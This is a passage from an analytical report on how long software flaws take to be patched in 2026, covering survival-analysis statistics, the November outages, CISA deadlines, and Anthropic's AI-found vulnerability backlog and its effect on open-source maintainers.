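The 43-day median is also longer than the 30 days that Project Zero gives users to install a fix before it publishes details of the flaw. The two periods are not exactly comparable, because Verizon's data covers different flaws and counts from when the organisation detects the flaw. Still, an organisation that takes six weeks to finish patching will often have some unprotected machines when details of the flaw are published.

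### Counting the flaws that nobody fixes

The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with patching records, reports a median of only nine days from detection to repair. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi) analyses more than a billion of these records, each covering one flaw on one machine, whereas Verizon's 43 days refer to patching a flaw fully. If the hospital has 100 servers and patches 60 of them within nine days but the last one on day 43, both figures describe it correctly.

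A median of completed repairs also leaves out the machines that nobody has patched, the same problem that made early repair times for syzbot's bugs look too short. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this error. It estimates the share of flaws still open after each period and counts an unfixed flaw as open for as long as it was observed, so it can include flaws that appeared shortly before the data end. For example, if 100 instances have a flaw and owners fix 20 of them in the first week, 80% are still open. The records for 30 of the remaining 80 end at that point. Owners fix 10 of the other 50 in the second week, so the estimated share still open falls by a fifth, to 64%. Throwing out the 30 incomplete records would give 57%, which is too optimistic, and assuming that all 30 stayed open would give 70%.

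Abbasi measures repair time from when CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue. After 28 days, 27% of instances were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Repairs then slow down. About 9% of instances, or roughly 47 million, had no prospect of being repaired soon under their owners' current methods.

Systems can remain unpatched for years. Orca Security, the firm where Nisimi works, reports that 46.2% of organisations are still exposed to Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the logging tool Log4j that became public in December 2021. An organisation counts as exposed if it has even one vulnerable system, so the share of machines that are vulnerable is probably far lower, though an attacker may need only one.

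Abbasi argues that defenders have reached a limit that more staff or tools cannot change, and only automatic repair will close the gap. Qualys sells such a system, and its own data do not fit the argument well. The share of instances open after 28 days fell from about 45% in the first of the four years to 27% in 2024 before rising again, so the supposed limit has changed considerably. The percentages imply that owners closed about 343 million instances within 28 days in 2025, 59% more than the roughly 216 million in 2024, but the total number of instances grew by 78%.

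Some of the growth in load may come from Qualys monitoring more customers or more machines. In Verizon's data, the number of flaws at the median organisation grew by 45%, which better reflects what a typical security team experienced.

### Why owners wait

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, asked 308 people who work on security why they postpone fixes. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that the most common answer was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). The article is by the head of a company that sponsored the survey and sells help with updates, but the first answer is not surprising. An administrator will probably face no consequences for delaying a patch, but installing a bad one can stop the business the same day.

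Owners test a patch on spare machines before they install it on important ones. They may then have to restart the system, which a hospital or a bank can do only at certain hours, and in large organisations somebody has to approve the change. Owners may not install a patch until several weeks after its release, on a night when nobody needs the server.

Waiting to update can even be safer. Attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new version of a popular library, and anyone who updates at once installs it. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use libraries within a day of release, and warns that this can make their applications less secure. An organisation that waits a few days gives others time to notice a malicious version, but stays exposed to any flaws a genuine one would fix.

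Other delays begin before anybody has a patch to test. Owners have to know which machines they have and what software those machines run, and many do not, as operators discovered during the PHP emergency in October 2026. Some equipment cannot be patched because its manufacturer has closed down or no longer supports it. The owner can disconnect it, shield it behind other equipment or replace it.

Assigning the work to somebody seems to help. In the Linux Foundation's survey, only 30% of teams had a dedicated group or role for AI threats. Of those teams, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without one. The role may not account for the whole difference, since well-run teams may be more likely to create one. Large companies can also hire more people, which two volunteers maintaining an image library can't do. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws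 that Mythos had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

### The outages of November 2026

The administrators' fear that patches would break things seemed to come true nationwide in the week from 12 November 2026, when outages hit email, flights, payments and a spy agency's internal network. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, counted 6.4 million US outage reports on the tracking site Downdetector. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software.

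Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected what was public about nine of the incidents. Six had at least a partial explanation.

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | a bug several months old |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | new network equipment in Arkansas overloaded an older system |
| 13 November | Workday | a backup site wrote to the live databases |
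| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | a software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | patches for PHP |
| 17 November | Apple | an internal update |

The NSA was the only case in which Hochstein found an explicit report of security patching. The aviation and Workday failures have other explanations. Apple's update and the change behind the bank's bug could both have been security fixes, but neither company has said so. United Airlines, Marriott and Anthropic also had outages that week, with no detailed cause on record.

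The evidence in the NSA case is fairly solid. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching, and several other sources in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* agreed. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the network that carries the agency's classified messages was disrupted for three days, although Matishak's sources said that intelligence work had continued.

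It is harder to tell whether haste caused the failure. The PHP patches came out on 21 October, almost four weeks before the NSA's own network failed, and NSA (2026) had urged everyone else to install them. An earlier article, *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026), quoted a person who said the network had been unstable for weeks. An old and fragile system may fail when somebody restarts it, even after a careful test.

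Officials described the wider link in different ways. Clayton told Congress that the incidents were separate and arose from maintenance and technical changes, a category that includes much more than security patches. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, complained that nobody had given a full explanation. Downdetector's head of research told Gioino that the cluster was partly a coincidence and that the longer-term trend was downward. On this evidence, patching caused one serious outage and may have contributed to a few more, which falls well short of the claim that hurried patches caused a whole week of outages.

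### Shorter deadlines for US agencies

Regulators have responded to slow patching by setting deadlines. In June 2026 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous flaws within three days. The previous rule had given them 14 days for most flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue and six months for those with an identifier from before 2021.

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive that contains the new rule, sets the deadline according to whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives total or only partial control of the machine. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by the security company Tenable, explains how these factors determine the deadline.

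| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | in the KEV catalogue, and gives total control |
| 3 days | not in the catalogue, but the machine is exposed, the attack can run automatically and it gives total control |
| 14 days | most other flaws in the catalogue, and some dangerous ones outside it |
| 60 days | an internal machine, with an automatic attack that gives partial control |
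| next major upgrade | none of the four risk factors applies |

The last row is as important as the first. At one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of flaw instances fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The directive therefore lets agencies spend more of their effort on dangerous flaws without hiring anybody. This works only if the ratings are right and available. Garrity, whose company sells ratings for flaws that CISA has not rated, calculates in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA has rated only 45.8% of published flaws for automation and impact, so agencies must assess the others themselves.

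Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there is no compliance data yet. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and noted that a three-day limit assumes a patch already exists. CISA did not penalise agencies that missed deadlines under the earlier directive, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

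On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported that agencies had two days left to meet a deadline set eight days after the patches came out. Eight days is much shorter than the 43 days in Verizon's data, but it also leaves less time for tests. The directive exempts national security systems, so the NSA's outage can't have come from rushing to meet this deadline, but rushing could cause similar outages at civilian agencies with old equipment.

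### Old RSA keys

A repair can be slow even when nobody has to write a patch. RSA, a method of encrypting and signing data, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Anyone who can factor the number behind a company's key can forge the company's signature, for example on a software update, and shorter numbers are easier to factor. NIST, the US standards agency, told federal agencies in 2011 to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013. The remedy is a longer key, usually at least 2,048 bits, which an ordinary computer can generate in seconds.

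Even after a company creates a new key, an attacker who breaks the old one can forge signatures until every device stops trusting it. Switching keys is simple for a website, because the owner installs a new certificate and browsers already accept longer keys. But a payment terminal or a factory controller may check its updates against a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. No update can change that key, so somebody has to replace the machine. AI could help a company find its short keys, but it could not shorten the time people need to order and install new equipment.

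### Which delays a better model could remove

In the hospital example, the maintainers took 88 days, the hospital took another 32, and the attacker had an exploit after 25. In the Linux kernel data, about half of the repair time passed before anybody posted a patch. If a model could write correct patches immediately, and this saved the same share of the maintainers' time in the hospital example, they would finish in about 44 days.

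| Change | Days to complete repair | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 95 days |
| Maintainers take half as long | 76 | 51 days |
| Hospital installs within 3 days | 91 | 66 days |
| Both | 47 | 22 days |

The better model would cut the flaw's time as a zero-day from 63 days to 19, but it would not shorten the 32 days after the release. The saving of 44 days is probably an overestimate, because nobody had read the report for part of the wait for a first kernel patch.

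Better models could also close many backport gaps, because adapting a known fix to an older version is a programming task with a correct example to follow. Maintainers would still have to publish the new releases and decide which versions to support. Models could do less about monthly release schedules or manufacturers that are slow to pass on other people's fixes. Better models would not change keys fixed in hardware or the hours when a hospital can restart its servers.

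Owners who delay patches for fear of breaking something might test AI-written ones less and install them sooner if experience showed that they almost never caused trouble. Owners seem unlikely to gain that confidence with current models, whose most common fault in Team Atlanta's tests was changing a program's normal behaviour. A few bad patches could make owners wait longer before installing any AI-written patch.

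A model that only speeds up patch writing could also add to the owners' workload. In Verizon's data, the typical organisation fixed about four known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) a year, whether it faced 11 or 16. If vendors released twice as many good patches and owners installed no more than before, the extra flaws would move from the maintainers' backlog to the owners', and attackers could use the published patches to find them.

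## Flaws found and fixed in the AI discovery surge of 2026

Most of the delays described so far occurred before AI models began finding flaws in large numbers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and since May the company has published running totals for open-source software. Researchers can use these totals to follow a large set of AI-found flaws from discovery to repair, although people disagree about how to interpret the totals.

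### What Mythos Preview could find

One of Mythos Preview's early finds was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. When a device connects to a bank's website, the library checks a certificate that proves the site belongs to the bank. Mythos Preview found a mistake in that check and built an attack that forged certificates, which would have made a criminal's copy of the site look genuine. The company behind the library, also called wolfSSL, was already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with other AI models, which had missed what Mythos Preview found. The findings led to eight CVEs (standard public identifiers for flaws) and a new release of the library.

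Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update on the programme that gave selected partners access to the model, reports similar results at other organisations. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. About 50 partners together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, which corresponds to an acceleration factor k above 10 in Faghani's model.

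The model found much less in curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. Its first scan produced five findings, which *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists as one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's main developer. A strong new model probably finds less in code that people have just searched with similar tools.

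### From candidate to patch

Anthropic has used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Every crash or suspected flaw that a model produces counts as a candidate. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers, for example when a project asks for the raw findings.

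By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The other May figures below come from the same update and a copy of that day's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The November figures, which cover 680 projects, come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
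|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports that maintainers had not answered rose from 145 to 1,452. This suggests that many projects had trouble reading their reports, let alone fixing the flaws.

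Anthropic calls human triage the slowest step, which is true of reporting but not of repair. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates by November, but between May and November they confirmed about 183 findings a week, while maintainers patched about 23. Faster triage alone would therefore mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queue.

Some findings are still at Anthropic, waiting to be reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had been through this review. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates of known bugs, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many real ones because its capacity is limited. By May some maintainers had also asked the company to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Until a flaw is reported, maintainers can fix it only if someone else finds it too.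 Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, and an attacker could also have found those flaws.

### Whether 217 or 629 flaws had a fix

In November, VulnCheck, where Garrity works, called the results "a staggering failure." Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date.

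Both numbers come from Anthropic. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in its public ledger, where each finding first appears only as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the details. Outsiders can later use the hash to check that Anthropic did not alter those details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends, usually 90 days after the report, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. A recent patch can therefore count towards the 629 before it is visible in the ledger.

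Neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck has given this explanation, but the numbers mostly fit it. The ledger's 7,349 entries are enough to include all 5,087 reported findings as well as the duplicates and withdrawals, so the other 412 patched flaws are probably in it under a different label. VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low, although some of the 442 may come from outside the ledger. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442.

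The delay can't fully explain the difference between the dashboard and the ledger, though. The dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, so if Anthropic had revealed each flaw 45 days after its patch, the ledger would have shown about that many fixes by November. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and may have kept some details private for longer. The best estimate of the number of fixes is 629, but outsiders can so far check only about a third of them.

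Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck also cited the 1,654 entries with this label as evidence that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but most of them show that Anthropic's models reported the same bug more than once. Outsiders can find a flaw while a report waits, as the 18 early patches show.

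### What the 94.2% true positive rate covers

The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, which Anthropic reports as a true positive rate of 94.2%. A finding counts as a true positive if the firm judges the bug to be real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because, for example, the program seldom reaches the faulty code.

VulnCheck asked how this rate could rise from 90.8% in May while duplicates and withdrawals piled up. Both can happen because a duplicate of a real bug is still a real bug. But the rate is a poor guide to how many reports give maintainers something new and important to fix. It also excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review, 63% of all its reports. The firms review the most serious-looking candidates first, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

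Curl shows how much the definition matters. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up. It sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities on 5 November. A few days later, VulnCheck found that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published so far. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, later gave the verdicts on all 45:

| Verdict | Reports |
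|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Anthropic could fairly call this a high true positive rate, though curl could also fairly complain that 40 of the vulnerability reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest severity level, so it might have accepted more of the reports as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

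wolfSSL's experience was similar, although the company described it more favourably. Its developers judged all but two of 74 reports from OSS Scanner to be valid, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, reports, and five of them became CVEs.

Unreviewed reports of serious flaws seem to be more reliable. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Professional testers found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for a normal report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Cornelißen points out that the testers check findings on Anthropic's behalf, and that nobody has published a similar test for the lower severity levels, where most of curl's reports fell.

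Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Maintainers know better how people use their software, but they may also have a reason to play down its flaws. The outside firms' figure in May was 62.4%, for a different set of findings, all of which Claude had rated high or critical.

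### How long the backlog would take to clear

Known patches rose by 532 between 22 May and 2 November, or about 22.7 a week. On 2 November 4,458 reported findings had no known patch. At the same pace, maintainers would need

4,458 / 22.7 ≈ 196 weeks

or nearly four years to patch them all.

This measures the backlog's size and is not a forecast. It assumes that Anthropic sends no more reports, but the total rose by about 149 a week over the same period. If that continued and every report needed a patch, maintainers would never catch up.

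On the other hand, many reports probably need no security patch. If all 1,862 reviewed reports described vulnerabilities but only 11% of the unreviewed ones did, the share at curl, there would be about 2,200 flaws in total. About 1,600 would remain, and clearing them at the same pace would take about 16 months. The share is probably higher elsewhere, because curl is unusually well tested and has strict standards.

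The reported pace of patching may be an underestimate, because Anthropic does not hear of every fix. Some maintainers release a patch without an advisory, so the company has to search the project's code for it. When it misses a patch, the backlog looks larger and the maintainers look slower than they are.

Many reports were also recent, so their maintainers might still have been within the customary 90-day deadline. This was a good explanation when Anthropic offered it in May, but it is unlikely to account for most of the backlog in November. Ninety days had passed by 20 August for all 1,596 findings reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those findings, 967 of them (61%) would still have had no known fix in November. The true share of neglected flaws is lower, because some of the findings were duplicates that Anthropic has since removed and 1,129 were reported without review.

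The pace of repair also changed little, while the number of reports without a patch tripled between May and November. The 421 patches on the dashboard in early September imply roughly 21 to 26 patches a week both before and after then.

The total doesn't measure how dangerous the unfixed flaws are. By 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 findings rated high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). They were evidently patching the serious ones first, so the danger may have fallen faster than the number of unfixed flaws. Anthropic also reported in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this figure is probably too low because it leaves out flaws that had no patch yet.

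### Who owns the code and who can fix it

Organisations that own their code and employ people to work on it have fixed AI-found flaws much faster than this. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a company's own code and suggests fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, companies used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, about 30 times as many per week as the maintainers on the dashboard patched. Anthropic says this is largely because a company fixing its own code doesn't have to wait for volunteers or go through coordinated disclosure.

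| Software | Who fixes it | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security customers' code | the companies that own it | not published | over 2,100 in three weeks |
| Firefox 150 | over 100 developers | not published | 271 in about two months |
| radare2 | one main maintainer | 372 | about 200 in four days |
| curl | a small team | 45, of which 41 were real problems | about 30 within weeks |
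| 70 projects that Trail of Bits examined | their maintainers | 2,036 | 466 |
| 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard | their maintainers | 5,087 | 629 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Anthropic hasn't published how many flaws Claude Security found, how serious they were or how many companies took part, so the 2,100 patches could be for most of the flaws or a small part. The Firefox figure counts only flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, so it excludes any that were still unfixed.

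radare2, a tool for taking apart compiled programs, is mostly the work of one person who maintains it as a hobby. He writes as pancake, and pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, describes receiving 372 reports from OSS Scanner at one in the morning. The project's policy was to fix and publish any known vulnerability within 24 hours. He found no false positives in the batch. His employer, the security company NowSecure, let him spend a couple of weeks on the reports, and with the help of several AI models he fixed about 200 in four days. At the dashboard's pace, maintainers of all 680 projects would take nearly nine weeks to fix that many.

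The repair experiments suggest caution about patches written this quickly, and pancake saw the same weaknesses in those Anthropic supplied. Anthropic's patches often treated the symptom instead of the cause, ignored design decisions or left similar bugs in nearby code. He reworked many of them and reviewed the results by hand. He kept finding more bugs as he fixed them, and when he had his own AI tools look for related mistakes, the 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a redesign.

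By the time Stenberg wrote his summary, curl's maintainers had also dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real problems reported to them. A few of the supplied patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix.

Curl and radare2 had both volunteered for OSS Scanner, and both had people who could drop other work. The dashboard shows a much lower share of fixes, probably because many projects had not volunteered and had nobody free to do the work. The cases suggest that ownership matters less than whether somebody who knows the code has time to repair it. Radare2 didn't have to hire anyone, but an employer had to give up a developer for a couple of weeks.

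Bugs may be more likely to get fixed when the report includes a proposed fix. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* lists 2,036 potential bugs that the security firm reported to 70 projects, most of them apparently with a proposed fix. Maintainers had accepted 466 fixes (23%), and another 213 were awaiting a decision. The 23% is almost twice the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard, but Trail of Bits counts accepted fixes even if they have not been released, and it may also have chosen more responsive projects. Both shares are within the 5 to 26% that Lbath and colleagues found for reports sent in bulk, so including a fix does not seem to remove the main obstacle.

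Among large vendors, Microsoft shows the clearest growth in fixes. By May it had warned that the number of patches would keep rising for some time. In October it fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A company with enough engineers can evidently fix many more flaws than before. The total doesn't show whether Microsoft's backlog shrank, because the company may have found even more flaws than it fixed.

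There is little public evidence for the Linux kernel, which would be a useful comparison because of syzbot's long record there. The CVEs that Anthropic has published from its ledger include only two kernel flaws, both of which let an ordinary user take control of a machine.

### What overloaded maintainers did

In 2025 maintainers complained mainly about AI reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg says such reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, another encryption library, told Anthropic that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that the company's raw findings were now as good as people's and sometimes better.

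Better reports have created a harder problem, because maintainers can't dismiss them. Curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI. Stenberg complains that they are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. Many describe combinations of options that no real user would choose, but someone still has to read each report because a few are serious.

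On 15 September an Anthropic researcher used OSS Scanner to report what Stenberg called one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Curl keeps a record in memory for each transfer. If a malicious server paused an upload and then cancelled it in a particular way, curl deleted the record but kept a pointer to where it had been. Curl could later store data from the server in that memory and treat part of it as the address of code to run. In theory, this let the server run its own commands on the user's machine, but an attacker would have needed to know a lot about that machine, and the most likely result was a crash. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours, brought forward its next release by two weeks and shipped the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

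By then curl's maintainers had already taken one break, accepting no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg wrote afterwards that they felt relieved within days and went back to work they had neglected. He knew of no harm from the pause but said it was too early to be sure. In *The curl summer of Bliss with Daniel and Stefan* (Bressers, 2026), a September podcast episode, two of the maintainers discussed how finding a flaw now took far less effort, while fixing one took as much as before.

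The pause stopped the reports only briefly. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anybody can help assess and fix them. Stenberg hopes this will spread the work and catch incomplete fixes before a release, because researchers now run each published fix through AI models to look for similar mistakes. He accepts that it will also give attackers slightly longer to use these flaws. The shortage of people therefore lengthens the exposure window, but only for these less severe flaws.

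Anthropic agrees that maintainers are overloaded. In May it wrote that the low number of patches reflected a "genuine problem" as well as undercounting and deadlines that had not yet passed. It has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a further $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help maintainers find and patch flaws. The credits can pay for drafting and testing patches, but not for a maintainer's time to review them.

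Anthropic created OSS Scanner mainly because it had too few reviewers. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by early October. Projects that join get findings without waiting for human review, usually with a way to reproduce the bug and often with a suggested patch. Unreviewed findings have no deadline, but a 90-day period may begin if Anthropic later confirms one.

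Cornelißen objects that the service leaves the checking to the maintainers who have to write the fixes, while its terms make them responsible for every mistake in a report or patch. Without a deadline, a real flaw can also sit unnoticed in an inbox. But projects choose to join and can leave, and maintainers had asked for nearly 5,000 raw reports before the service began. A project with its own security staff may well prefer a quick unreviewed report to a checked one that arrives months later.

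His stronger objection is that the service helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A library with two volunteer maintainers, like the one in the image example, would stay in the slower queue until somebody had time to review its findings.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did more checking before reporting flaws. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 17 each. That is much easier to handle than 372 reports in one night. But somebody has to pay for the checking, and any real flaws among the discarded findings stay unfixed.

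### What the public record leaves out

The dashboard is good evidence of a capacity gap in open-source software. Reports arrived more than six times as fast as known patches, and the pace of repair hardly rose as the backlog grew. Unimportant or mistaken reports explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because 61% of even the early reports had no known fix (somewhat less after removing duplicates). Models' limited skill at repair makes the gap worse. The maintainers of curl and radare2 would have had much less to do if the suggested patches had been reliable.

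The same evidence includes much less information about commercial software. By May, Anthropic's partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in their own code. The open-source projects had an estimated 6,202, and nobody had yet reviewed most of those flaws. There is no public total of how many flaws the partners have fixed. Cloudflare announced that it had found 2,000 bugs, but Anthropic's account does not include how many it had repaired. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These examples are encouraging, but companies choose which ones to publish and rarely disclose how many flaws they have left to fix.

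If most partners fix flaws as quickly as Mozilla did, the dashboard overstates the overall gap, because it covers the software that depends most on volunteers. If they don't, thousands of serious flaws could be waiting for fixes in private queues that outsiders can't count. Keeping these flaws private protects customers who haven't yet installed a patch, so full figures will come late, if at all.

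VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026 by early November. Other people's AI tools account for an unknown share of the rest. Even a complete count of released patches would not show how many systems had installed them, and Anthropic notes that a patch on its dashboard may not be widely installed.

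## Whether attackers used the gap

By November 2026, thousands of AI-found flaws had no known fix, but a flaw does harm only when an attacker uses it. Writing for Google Cloud in April, deSouza (2026) predicted in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that AI would eventually make code harder to attack than ever, but that the transition would create a "critical window of risk". Attackers have since used more flaws than before, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in discoveries. Researchers can trace few of the recorded attacks to flaws that AI found first.

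### What "time to exploit" measures

"Time to exploit" can mean the time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit, or from disclosure to the first known attack. If a vendor discloses a flaw on 1 June, a researcher posts a working exploit on 6 June and the first known attack comes on 15 June, the time to exploit is five days by the first measure and 14 by the second.

The measured time to a working exploit depends on which exploits people can see. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for 2025. Fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and counting them would date the first working exploit too early. Missing private exploits can date it too late. VulnCheck (2026) found that a third of the 2025 flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks still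 had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time to the first attack from the release of the patch. It includes zero-days, which attackers use before the patch is released, so its average can be negative. Suppose attackers first use four flaws 5, 10, 15 and 20 days after their patches, an average of 12.5 days. If they also use one zero-day 63 days before its patch, the average drops to −2.6 days, although they were no faster with the other four. A falling average can mean that attackers work faster, that they use more zero-days or that vendors take longer to patch zero-days.

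Published figures also cover different sets of flaws. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026. But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days from publication to the first evidence of an attack in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. It includes every flaw with new evidence of an attack, regardless of the flaw's age.

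The drop from 120 to 80 days doesn't prove that attackers got faster, because a surge in newly published flaws gives them more recent flaws to choose from, which by itself lowers the median. Garrity also counted the flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication and found about 200 in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025.

### Google's study

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines flaws disclosed and exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig reported in *Google* (2026).

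*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 0.23% of disclosed flaws, or one in 431, which implies about 61,000 disclosed flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a total of 48,150 for 2025, which would make that year's exploited share about 0.26%. The share therefore fell slightly, but the number of exploited flaws rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 a month to 17.6.

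Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves roughly 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. The researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse patches and announcements than to discover new flaws. The numbers are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it. Zero-days account for about three of the seven additional flaws a month.

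All the growth was in flaws that Google rates High Risk, meaning an attacker can do serious damage without overcoming any major obstacle. Attackers used 28 of these in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. They used about eight other flaws a month in both years. This makes the increase more worrying than the total suggests, unless Google raises a flaw's rating because attackers are using it.

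Two other counts of exploited flaws show less growth. In the second quarter of 2026, Rapid7 (2026) recorded 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity, twice as many as a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at about 40. Garrity counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months.

| Count | Periods compared | Growth in recorded flaws | Growth in exploited flaws |
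|---|---|---|---|
| Google | monthly average, 2025 and January to August 2026 | about 90% | about 67% |
| Garrity | second half of 2025 and first half of 2026 | 45% | 10% |
| Rapid7 | second quarters of 2025 and 2026 | 100% | roughly none |

In all three counts, exploitation grew more slowly than discovery. Google's data also include July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month, so some of the difference may reflect attacks that began after the other two counts ended.

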